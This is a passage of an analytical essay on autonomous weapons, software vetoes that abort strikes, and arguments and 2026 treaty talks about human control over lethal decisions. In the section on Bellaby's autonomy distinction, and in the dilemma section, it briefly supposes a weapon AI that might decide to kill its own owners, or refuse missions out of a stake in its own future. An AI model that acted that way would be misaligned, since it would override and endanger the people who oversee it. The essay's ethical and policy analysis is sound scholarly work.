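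A software veto keeps the soldier in place, with his fear and whatever compassion he has, and might catch some of his mistakes, so nobody has to choose between passionate soldiers and dispassionate machines. A tired officer makes more errors for the veto to catch, but she is probably also more tempted to leave the checking to the software.

A warning might also make people pause. This could help someone who is about to shoot because they haven't noticed a white flag, but not someone who already knows that shooting is wrong. In 2011 a British marine, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, killed a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and then told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention, so he would have learned nothing new from a screen that labelled the man "surrendering". Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use the case to show that ignorance does not explain every war crime. They also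 cite an inquiry in Australia that found credible evidence that 25 Australian military personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan.

*A Taste of Armageddon*, by Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, suggests that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk of moral injury by relieving soldiers of killing. Moral injury is the lasting psychological damage that combat can do to a person's conscience, and the paper treats it as a form of character deterioration. This is nearly the reverse of Vallor's worry, since the same experience could give a soldier practice in judgment and also damage her. A veto offers little of this relief because people still order the killing, though it might spare some of them from knowing they had destroyed an ambulance.

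### When a check adds to human care

A veto most clearly supplements human checks when it checks something that nobody else could. If an ambulance arrives after launch and the missile has lost its link, the software isn't replacing a human check, because no person could make one. But staff can find out before launch whether a warehouse has become a hospital, and the temptation to check less carefully arises in cases like this. The force should therefore require the same checks it would require for a missile with no veto, and nobody should be able to cite the veto as a reason for approving a strike.

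The staff also need enough time and people to do those checks. An officer may be as conscientious as ever, but she can't call the aid group if the ministry has cut the job of keeping its contact details. If officials use the machine's veto to justify a smaller targeting staff or a higher daily quota of strikes, the veto has replaced human care, whatever the manual says about human responsibility.

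With a tool like Athena AI, it would help if people formed their own view before seeing the label, at least when they have time. They could then treat a disagreement with the label as a reason to look again. The display should not show a green tick when the software has found nothing, because a tick suggests that the software has confirmed the target is lawful. False alarms have to be rare enough that people still investigate every alarm.

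Defenders could also argue that the software saves officers effort. Wood and Rebera suggest treating practical judgment as a finite resource. If software reliably handles a tedious task, such as comparing coordinates with a no-strike list, officers may have more attention left to judge whether a lawful strike is worth the deaths it would cause. The benefit depends on officers using that attention to make this judgment rather than to approve more targets.

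To prevent deskilling, officers would need regular practice without the software, including cases in which the right decision is to call off a lawful attack. They could also learn from aborted attacks. If they are told that a missile aborted because it detected a hospital, the people who chose the target can work out how they missed it. Without the abort, they would learn of the mistake only after the strike had killed patients. If only the manufacturer receives the report, it may improve the software without the officers learning from their mistake.

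Armed forces could test whether these measures work. They could hide protected sites in the target files for an exercise, tell half the staff that their missiles have a veto, and count how many sites each group catches before launch. The exercise would have to last for weeks, and the veto would have to be right nearly always, for complacency to develop. If the staff who expected a veto missed many more sites, the force would know that its veto was replacing human care, and could compare the number of extra mistakes with the number the veto would catch.

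## Whether any degree of machine ethics could make the delegation right

An armed force could pass such a test and still be wrong to let machines choose targets. The critics' fourth premise is that people must choose whom to kill and answer for the choice. If it is right to let a machine that follows good rules choose instead, the premise is false, and people may be justified in accepting delegated killing because of ethical software.

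The ICRC divides objections to autonomous weapons into two types, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Better engineering might remove those that depend on the limits of technology, such as the objection that software can't tell a farmer from a fighter. The others would remain however capable the machines became.

### The outcome argument

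Arkin's case for robots with an ethical governor can be set out in three steps:

1. Soldiers kill innocent people, both through crimes and by mistake.
2. Governed robots would kill fewer.
3. If an attack is justified, an armed force may carry it out in whatever lawful way kills the fewest innocent people, and perhaps it must.

Arkin concludes that using such robots would be permissible, and the argument may even show that it would be a duty. The robots only have to be better than the average soldier. The philosopher Don Howard defends this standard in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted, or saw and did not report, "staggering". He adds that a robot has no life to protect, so when in doubt it can hold its fire in situations where a soldier might rightly shoot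 in self-defence. The robot needs no moral insight to do this, but its owners must be willing to lose expensive machines.

Howard also writes that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have carried out the 2015 attack on the hospital in Afghanistan, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates. He is probably right, but a weapon that can only veto a human's order to fire could make the same check, so the example doesn't support a drone that chooses for itself.

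"Better than the average soldier" is also a fairly low standard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that soldiers at checkpoints wrongly shoot eight of every 10,000 people they stop, while robots would wrongly shoot five. Soldiers advised by the robots' software might wrongly shoot only two. Asaro, who doubts that any benchmark could measure ethics, raises this objection, arguing that if software could tell civilians from combatants better than any human, armed forces should use it to help soldiers decide, not to replace their judgment.

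Advice may not work well in practice. In the experiment with 81 Australian cadets, accurate labels made no noticeable difference to their decisions. Nobody can use advice if the link to the weapon is down or an incoming missile is seconds away. The outcome argument for letting the machine decide is much stronger in those situations.

The second step is also more plausible where few civilians are present than where robots would have to pick out fighters in a crowd. Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that they might identify targets more reliably than people in restricted settings, such as attacks on tanks, aircraft or warships in a defined area. Howard makes a similar distinction between Britain's Brimstone missile and a robot guarding a checkpoint. In its autonomous mode, the missile needs to tell tanks from passenger vehicles within a set field of fire, while the robot would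 need much finer judgment.

### Whether fewer deaths would be enough

Even a very good robot would kill some innocent people. Sparrow suggests that the right standard for protecting them may be perfection, since nobody can excuse negligently killing two civilians by pointing out that other troops usually kill three. Simpson and Müller draw on the ethics of imposing risk to argue that some malfunctions in robots' use of lethal force could still be permissible.

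An invented example shows why risk matters. An army is going to fight in a town of 10,000 civilians. Soldiers would kill 30 of them by mistake and robots would kill 10, but nobody knows in advance who would die. Sending robots cuts each civilian's risk from 0.3% to 0.1%, so even the 10 whom robots would kill have a good reason beforehand to prefer robots.

Sparrow objects that civilians who prefer robots to frightened troops are choosing under threat, so their preference isn't meaningful consent. The objection is good if the army could stay away. If the army has a just cause and no better option, the lower risk to civilians still seems a strong reason to send the robots. The outcome argument can help an army choose how to fight a justified battle, but it can't show that the battle is justified.

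### Robots that learn to be good

Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation in war. He and others therefore want to supplement Arkin's rules with machine learning, so that a robot acquires habits of moral response much as a child does. Arkin objects that people could neither reliably predict such a robot nor reconstruct its reasons. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and that their explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations, and he asks why robots should have to do better.

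A lieutenant who cannot adequately explain a decision can face a court martial. An army can also remove one bad officer, whereas a thousand robots with the same trained network would all have the same fault.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, adds that a learning system has to extrapolate from its training to new situations. The less a situation resembles its training, the more likely the system is to do something that nobody expected or could justify. For example, a robot might learn to spare people who wave white cloth, and then meet someone surrendering with a blue shirt. Learning might help it recognize the shirt as a sign of surrender, but only tests could show how often it would. If learning reduced wrongful killings, it would strengthen the outcome argument, but Asaro would still object to letting the robot decide.

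### Human agency in decisions to kill

Asaro separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well from whether it ought to make them. He argues that the authority to initiate lethal force must stay with a person who makes an informed and considered decision. A commander can delegate this authority to a subordinate, who is also responsible, but not to a machine. Having a poorly trained person press "approve" for a stream of targets would not satisfy him either.

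Asaro supports this with an analogy to courts. Even if software convicted the guilty and acquitted the innocent more accurately than any jury, he would reject automated trials, because he thinks justice includes the right to question the rules and appeal to human understanding.

The analogy is imperfect because armies don't give enemy soldiers a hearing. An officer may lawfully shell a trench and kill everyone in it without considering them individually. If Asaro's principle requires individual consideration, it makes a lot of ordinary artillery fire wrong. If considering the trench as a whole is enough, a defender of autonomous weapons can ask why a commander may not consider the tanks in a valley as a group and send such a weapon after them.

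The ICRC makes a more flexible version of the objection. It holds that preserving human agency requires a sufficiently close connection between the user's intent and the consequences of the specific attack, in addition to human involvement in developing, deploying and activating the weapon. This allows some autonomy if people limit the weapon's tasks, targets, area and period of operation. The ICRC is most concerned about weapons that target people directly, and suggests that ethics may rule these out altogether.

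Rules encoded in a weapon can bring its results closer to the user's intentions. A commander whose drone will never fire near a school can predict its attacks better than one whose drone has no such rule. But predicting that a drone will shoot somebody in a village is different from deciding that a particular person there should die. More rules can reduce the number of possible victims, but the drone still selects among those who remain.

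Ethik und Militär's *Digital Escalation Potential* argues that an AI's decisions have causes but not reasons, so people make the moral decision earlier, when they delegate. It nevertheless favours embedding ethical principles in digital systems, so one can oppose delegation and still want a missile to contain rules.

### Respect for the people attacked

Sparrow had earlier argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's killings. In Ethics & International Affairs (2016), he raised a different objection, based on respect. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and target him because of something about him, such as his part in the fighting. If a robot picks the target, Sparrow worried, "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether that person should die.

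The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* argues that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat people. But it holds that people maintain respect for those affected when they themselves decide to kill, or when they act on a decision support system's output.

Sparrow recognized a difficulty with his own argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know whom she will kill, and someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. If these people can have the right relationship with their victims, perhaps a commander who uses a robot as a tool can too. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. It also suggests that if sending soldiers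 would be permissible and robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots would be consistent with respect.

Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. He thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful, and that this shared view helps make it so.

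This makes Sparrow's objection vulnerable to changes in public opinion. The nine-country survey found that people in almost every country were, on average, mildly accepting of an autonomous defence system. If they came to feel the same way about robots that hunt people, Sparrow would lose much of his case. This is especially awkward for critics of ethical labels, because a label that made robot killing acceptable to nearly everyone might also make it less disrespectful, and so help to justify it.

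Sparrow could reply that convention determines how we show respect, not whether we owe it, and that acceptance based on a misleading label shouldn't count. This is reasonable, but he would then need to explain what is disrespectful about robot killing apart from people's reactions to it.

Howard doubts that remote warfare dehumanizes drone operators. They often watch a target for hours and see his wife and children, which may help explain their high reported rates of trauma. If so, they are distressed because they see the target as a person, and replacing them with robots, which a student of Howard's suggested with deliberate irony as the solution to dehumanization, would remove that recognition along with the distress.

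### A dilemma for ethical weapons

A designer might hope to answer these objections by making the machine more ethical. There are two possible results:

- If the machine falls short of full ethical agency, it cannot take responsibility for a killing or have the kind of reasons that the objectors require.
- If the machine is a full ethical agent, it is answerable for what it does, and it may have claims of its own against being used as a weapon.

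Bellaby explains the gap between these machines by distinguishing acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously if it works unsupervised within a framework people have given it. It would have autonomy only if it examined that framework and could reject any part of it. A soldier can refuse an unjust order for reasons his trainers never gave him. A veto-only missile can also block an attack, but only in situations its programmers have specified or trained it to recognize.

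Bellaby thinks a weapon with real autonomy would be useless to an army. He imagines a machine that reasons impartially from a right to life. It might calculate that killing its owners would cause the least harm overall, or decide that disease and hunger were bigger threats than the enemy. He exaggerates the problem a little, because armies already rely on people who can disobey, and they expect soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. But officers have long experience of what human soldiers fear and care about, and they would know much less about what might influence such a machine's decisions.

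The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should build ones that interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that changed its behaviour after criticism might kill fewer people by mistake. But, as with Arkin's guilt variable, a robot could change in response to blame without deserving it, so the proposal does not settle whether a machine could be answerable without being a full agent.

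A full ethical agent might deserve blame, but it might also deserve better treatment than a weapon. If it had a stake in its own future, its owners would need to justify sending it on a one-way mission, just as they would with a soldier. Its willingness to go would not be enough if the manufacturer had designed it to want to fight. Children raised for war may also be willing, and we don't think that makes it right to use them. If the machine did consent freely, it would be a recruited soldier, and the army could hardly continue to own it.

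A defender could argue that these claims don't necessarily follow, because a machine might understand moral reasons and act on them without feeling anything, and it may be impossible to wrong a thing that feels nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether moral agency requires consciousness. But Sparrow's doubts about whether anyone could punish a machine would fully apply to one that couldn't suffer, and such a machine could still refuse to fight.

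The dilemma is a problem for anyone who claims that building ethics into a robot makes up for the missing human decision, however many rules the robot has. Defenders who rely only on outcomes avoid the dilemma because they can accept that a governed robot has no moral agency and still argue that fewer innocent people die.

### Why nobody asks a bullet to reflect

Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, a 2015 essay adapted from testimony at a United Nations meeting, suggests that if robots have no capacity for respect, objectors make "a category mistake" by holding them to a standard based on that capacity. Nobody requires a bullet or a guided missile to be considerate before it strikes, or a war dog to reflect morally, although a dog comes closer to human thought than a machine does.

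The essay also argues that soldiers probably don't meet this standard. Few of them consider an enemy's hopes and fears before firing, and some act from hatred. If war does require moral reflection, perhaps the designers and commanders can do it.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the robot itself is disrespectful. It is less effective against Asaro and the ICRC, whose demands are about people. We don't ask a bullet to reflect, since the person who fired it chose the target and could have reflected. When a robot selects the target, perhaps nobody has thought about the person it kills.

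A handler who points at an armed man and releases a war dog has chosen whom to attack. If he instead lets the dog loose in a village to attack anyone it takes for an enemy, he has left that choice to the dog. It would still be silly to blame the dog, but we would object to what the handler did, even if the dog were usually right.

Designers and commanders can do some of the moral reflection before an attack. A commander who knows that all the tanks in a valley belong to the enemy can decide in advance that destroying any of them would be justified, so it may matter little which one the weapon selects. When the targets are people, the morally important fact may emerge only at the last moment, when a fighter drops his rifle or turns out to be 12 years old. Designers can anticipate such events only in general terms.

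The essay leaves the question open. It discusses a German law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, which the courts struck down in 2006 partly because it treated passengers as objects and numbers. Computers process everyone as numbers, so robots might raise a similar concern. But the passengers were innocent people whom the state would have sacrificed to save others, while enemy combatants are normally lawful targets. The German decision therefore gives only limited support for objecting to robots that attack combatants.

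### The positions applied to two weapons

In one case, staff choose a supply depot and launch a veto-only missile, which aborts if it detects an ambulance. In the other, a governed robot enters a village with orders to attack enemy fighters. There it decides whom to shoot among four people with rifles: a sentry, a wounded fighter crawling away, a farmer guarding his goats, and a boy who has picked up his brother's gun.

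| Position | Veto-only missile | Robot choosing among people |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome argument | Supports it if people order and check strikes as carefully as before | Supports it only if the robot kills fewer innocents than the available alternatives, including soldiers with software advice |
| Human agency | No objection to the veto, because people chose the depot | Objects, because nobody decided which of the four to kill |
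| Respect | The missile is no less respectful than an ordinary one | Objects, unless the commander's order is enough to show respect for each person |
| Bellaby's distinction | The machine needs no autonomy to stop a strike | People are responsible for choices they can't directly control |
| Bullet comparison | Fits, because people selected the target | Fits poorly, because nobody considered these four people |

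*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published but has not endorsed, may challenge the table. It proposes that everyone has a right not to be killed on the decision of a machine. It also considers a missile that aborts when it detects people near its target. The author thinks this would appear to be an improvement, but adds that "the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill".

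That is true in the sense that the software determines whether the strike goes ahead. But people chose the depot, and the veto can only stop the strike. The essay itself proposes drawing the line where a machine decides to use force against a human being, so a critic could ban the robot in the village and still allow the veto.

If that robot would wrongly kill one villager and the best-advised soldiers would wrongly kill 100, people who put human agency first have to accept 99 more wrongful deaths to keep the decision human. Asaro would still insist on a human decision. His position is hard to accept at such a large margin, though it is more attractive if the difference is small or uncertain. The two sides are also concerned about partly different people, since the outcome argument covers the farmer and the boy, while the objection from respect also covers the sentry, whom the robot may lawfully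 kill.

A veto can avoid this conflict only if people really choose the targets. Suppose staff order strikes on all 400 buildings in a district, knowing that most are homes, and rely on an unusually capable veto to abort every strike except those on military sites. If 60 strikes go ahead, people chose all 400 buildings on paper, but the software decided which 60 to destroy. The objections to the robot would then apply to the veto weapon too. The rule that nobody may cite the veto as a reason for approving a strike would prevent this, because without the veto the staff could never justify ordering all 400 strikes.

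## What a ban or a weapons standard would do about ethical machinery

A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets might not cover the strike on 400 buildings, because the staff officially chose every one. Broadening it to all targeting software might outlaw the veto that stops a strike on an ambulance. Galliott and Scholz accuse campaigners of wanting the broader treaty. Whether that accusation is accurate depends on what campaigners ask for.

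### Whether campaigners would ban the veto

In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt argue against a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. They argue that military AI can make attacks more selective, and that a ban would deter contractors from developing ethical standards while militias carried on in secret. They also complain that nobody has defined an autonomous weapon precisely, so a ban would cover either every autonomous technology or none.

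The campaigners' current demands are narrower than a ban on AI in weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the Red Cross, civil society groups and many governments support a two-part treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and allow all others only under such control. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots takes much the same position. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and to confine the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. It also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

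None of these demands would prohibit a veto-only missile, because it doesn't look for a target. The broad definition of autonomous weapons that Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to adopt might cover such a missile, but the group wanted that definition to set the scope of regulations as well as prohibitions. A missile that people aim at one building should be able to satisfy a rule about human control.

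The charge is fair for robots with an ethical governor. All three organisations would ban the robot that chooses among people in a village, even if trials showed it killed fewer civilians than soldiers would. The ICRC's restriction would also stop the drone that searches for supply depots if those depots were converted warehouses, since a warehouse is not a military objective by nature. Anyone persuaded by the outcome argument will consider this a real drawback.

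Galliott and colleagues want the MinAI framework to inform the design of any autonomous weapon, which makes the two cases harder to separate. A drone that picks its own targets and runs MinAI's software raises very different moral problems from the missile, and a campaigner can oppose the drone without opposing the missile.

Their prediction that a ban would discourage protective research is plausible but has little evidence behind it. They discuss Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon project on recognizing objects in drone video, but attribute it to staff protests and public pressure. Their complaint that there was no agreed definition was reasonable when they made it, but states have since agreed on one.

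### The definition that states agreed

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. On the evening of 4 September 2026, the chair let the session run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report after midnight.

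The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person sets the parameters of the targets. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, its chair put on record how members understood the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is autonomous if it selects targets within a class, which he distinguished from a specific group of targets that the attacking personnel have determined, such as a particular enemy formation.

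This reading gives fairly clear answers for most of the weapons in the debate:

- A veto-only missile sent to a depot that staff have identified is outside the definition.
- A drone told to find depots in a district is inside it, with or without a governor.
- A missile that aborts at one depot and then looks for another is inside it, unless staff had already chosen the second depot.

The definition probably also covers a missile whose software could select targets but whose owner uses it only for vetoes, because the definition is based on capability. To stay outside it, a manufacturer would have to leave target selection out of the software, since switching it off might not be enough.

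The definition leaves a gap in the case of the 400 buildings. Staff chose that group of targets themselves, so on a literal reading the weapon selected nothing, even though its software decided which 60 buildings to destroy. States could close the gap by treating a strike as machine-selected if staff would not have ordered it without the veto. The ICRC (2026) called the July draft of the definition workable and warned states not to narrow it, but keeping the definition broad would not close this gap.

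### What the texts require of human judgment

In 2019 the convention's members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one, people must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Under another, states should not anthropomorphize these technologies when they make policy, so policymakers following it would have to ignore a claim that a drone has a moral compass. But the principles are not legally binding, and this one applies to governments making policy, so companies can still make that claim in their marketing.

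The December draft repeats the accountability principle and adds that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Stop Killer Robots welcomed the wording in *Box V* (2026). An official who answered questions about a bombed hospital by saying that the ethical governor had approved the strike would contradict that wording.

The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should have a human assess the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and either people should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself. By including self-disabling, the draft encouraged at least one simple form of built-in restraint. Human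 Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. A built-in veto need not conflict with this if, before launch, the commander authorizes the conditions for aborting.

In the final week, delegates argued over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment", according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel thought the first version might suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Singapore said continuous control was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but said people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack.

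Israel also said that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, and Britain wanted the text to recognize controls applied to the system itself. Both positions are sensible up to a point, since a programmer who writes a rule against attacking hospitals is exercising judgment. But they would also let a state cite an ethical governor as evidence that its drone operates under human judgment. That would be the legitimation critics fear, even if nobody called the drone ethical. The state's claim would be harder to defend under the ICRC's test, because a general rule in software is not evidence that somebody considered the circumstances of a particular attack.

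The adopted report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on late changes that removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also cut the reference to ethical considerations, which in the December draft called for people in the chain of command to give ethics due regard. Losing traceability may matter more in practice, because investigators would need a traceable record to find out why a veto failed.

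The report is not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026 and gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

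Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. States could also negotiate in the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, but a treaty made there might not include the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

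Russia's position shows how a claim about protection can be used to argue against new rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons from the standpoint of humanitarian law. He did not mention ethical software, and nothing suggests that he changed anyone's mind. But a government that could show a drone governed by such software could make the same argument more persuasively.

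### Legal review and certification

States that want protective software can install it without waiting for a treaty. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the weapon includes a software veto, reviewers must examine it, but Article 36 doesn't require states to install one. An ordinary missile that can't recognize an ambulance will normally pass review, because commanders can use it lawfully against many targets.

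In its weapons reviews, a state could also ask whether a feasible protective function would reduce the expected harm to civilians. The law offers some support, since attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. But lawyers usually apply that duty to the weapons a force already has, so it doesn't clearly require a ministry to buy better ones. The new question would therefore be national policy unless states wrote it into an international instrument.

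Reviews also depend heavily on states' honesty, because states review their own weapons and seldom publish the results. The December draft encouraged them to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, insisted in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Galliott and Scholz's plan to publish MinAI's code would give outsiders a far better chance of finding its faults.

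Procurement may be the best time to intervene. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute note on the UN disarmament office's page for the expert group (UNODA, 2026), this is when officials specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and check that a weapon performs as promised. If the contract doesn't require a measured detection rate at dusk, for example, the lawyers may have no such figure to review.

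Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a former US Navy pilot who became a professor of robotics, proposes a certification standard as an alternative to a ban. People would certify that a target is legitimate, and testers would certify that the weapon identifies targets significantly better than humans do in similar circumstances. The article also proposes ending the indemnity that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. Without it, they would have a strong reason to report bad test results.

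One of its examples shows why certifiers would need to define the task carefully. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. A veto triggered by red crosses could have passed every test and still allowed the strike. A check against a list of protected buildings would have helped only if the list gave the embassy's correct address.

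Certifying a veto should be easier than certifying a weapon that selects targets, because testers can mostly count missed emblems and false alarms. Even so, high standards need a lot of tests. If software misses a share *m* of red crosses, the probability that it detects *n* in a row is

$$(1-m)^n$$

Testers need 14 detections in a row to be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than one in five emblems, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. They need 299 in a row to be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. They would also need separate sets of tests for dusk, smoke and damaged emblems, and might have to repeat them after a major software update.

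### Who can keep a restraint in place

A certificate describes the weapon as tested, but its owner may later want a different one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how little a supplier can do about this. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use".

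The dispute was about terms of use, which limit what a customer may do with a product. Nobody proposed removing ethical reasoning from a weapon, and the case provides no evidence about whether such reasoning works. But a firm that sold missiles with a mandatory veto could find itself in a similar position, because a buyer that disliked losing strikes to false alarms could look for a supplier that made the veto optional.

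A defender of the Pentagon could reply that an elected government should decide how its forces fight, and that a company has no democratic authority to do so. That is a reasonable objection to relying on suppliers for restraint, but it leaves the government to restrain itself. Human Rights Watch says a Pentagon memo in January apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Galliott and colleagues trust the armed forces of democracies to test new weapons thoroughly and reject dangerous ones, but the memo is a reason for less confidence if Human Rights Watch has read it correctly.

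The United States did not soften its position in Geneva afterwards. When the experts met the following week, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It had opposed similar wording a year earlier, so the dispute with Anthropic doesn't explain its stance. In September, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment even in a non-binding text.

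If a contract allows any lawful use, the law becomes the main restraint. Human Flag, a small advocacy group that submitted a paper to the experts, argues that this should affect how engineers justify safeguards. A company that drops a safeguard based on its own policy risks only its reputation. But if the safeguard helps a force recognize surrendering people, whom the law protects, an officer who removes it may have to justify the decision to an investigator. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this argument, since forces lawfully use many weapons that cannot recognize surrender. A treaty requiring the safeguard would settle the matter for the states that joined.

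### Four possible rules

States could respond to ethical machinery with one or more of four rules. They could ban machines from selecting targets. They could go further and allow software to stop attacks but not to select or recommend targets. They could also require vetoes on certain weapons, or restrict what sellers and officials claim about a weapon's ethics. In the table, "false legitimacy" means the acceptance a weapon gains because people have a misleading impression of what it does.

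| Rule | Effect on protection | Effect on false legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban target selection by machines | Prevents wrongful killings by such weapons, but gives up any lives they would have saved | Removes the delegation that a label could excuse, though people may still approve a machine's suggestions without thinking |
| Allow vetoes only | Keeps the benefit of vetoes and avoids bad recommendations, but gives up good ones | Also prevents hasty approval of a machine's suggestions |
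| Require vetoes | Probably the largest direct gain, if people order and check strikes as before | May increase it, because sellers can present compliance as proof that a weapon is humane |
| Restrict ethical claims | Little direct effect, though commanders may learn more about a weapon's limits | Deals with the label itself, but has to cover exaggerated accuracy too |

A complete ban on letting machines select targets would be hard to defend because, as in Singapore's example, a ship's crew may have no time to choose which incoming missile to shoot down. Destroying a missile also rarely endangers civilians, so critics could accept an exception for defence against munitions without giving up much. The ban's main drawback is that it would rule out robots even if they turned out to be clearly better than soldiers, as Howard hopes they will be. States could reduce this drawback by banning only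 weapons that target people and restricting the others along the lines the ICRC suggests.

A rule allowing only vetoes would forbid the AI agent that compiles a target file and leaves out the aid group's report, but it would also forbid software that finds a mistake in the file and suggests a safer target. The rule would be hard to enforce, because armies already use a great deal of software to analyse intelligence and an inspector would struggle to say when analysis becomes a recommendation.

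The case for requiring vetoes depends partly on price. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $1 million, so a $20,000 veto (a figure invented for this example) would add about 2% to its price. The same veto would make a $1,000 drone 21 times as expensive. A rule that covered all guided weapons would push armies towards unguided shells, which can't abort, so it would make sense to start with expensive guided weapons. The rule should also require staff to make the same checks they made before the veto was added.

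Requiring vetoes without limiting target selection would be risky. A manufacturer could fit the approved veto to a drone that hunts people and accurately advertise the drone as meeting an international humanitarian standard. This would encourage the inference critics worry about, that delegating killing to machines is legitimate. If states also banned weapons that select people as targets, the manufacturer could not lawfully sell that drone in those states but could still fit the veto to missiles.

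Restricting claims is the least demanding of the four rules, and any defence ministry could adopt it without a treaty. There is little evidence that the word "ethical" by itself increases acceptance, so the benefit may be small. But the rule would not remove any safeguards from weapons, and researchers could still use "explicit ethical agent" as a technical term in journals. It would have to cover claims about accuracy, which can win support for a weapon without mentioning ethics. It should also cover scores for "ethical readiness", such as those DARPA hopes to develop.

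Such a rule would require a bidder to replace the phrase "ethical targeting" in its offer to a ministry with a description like "aborts on detecting a red cross; missed 4 of 100 in daylight and 31 of 100 at dusk". An official reading this would know to ask what the missile is for and whether the military plans to fire it at dusk.
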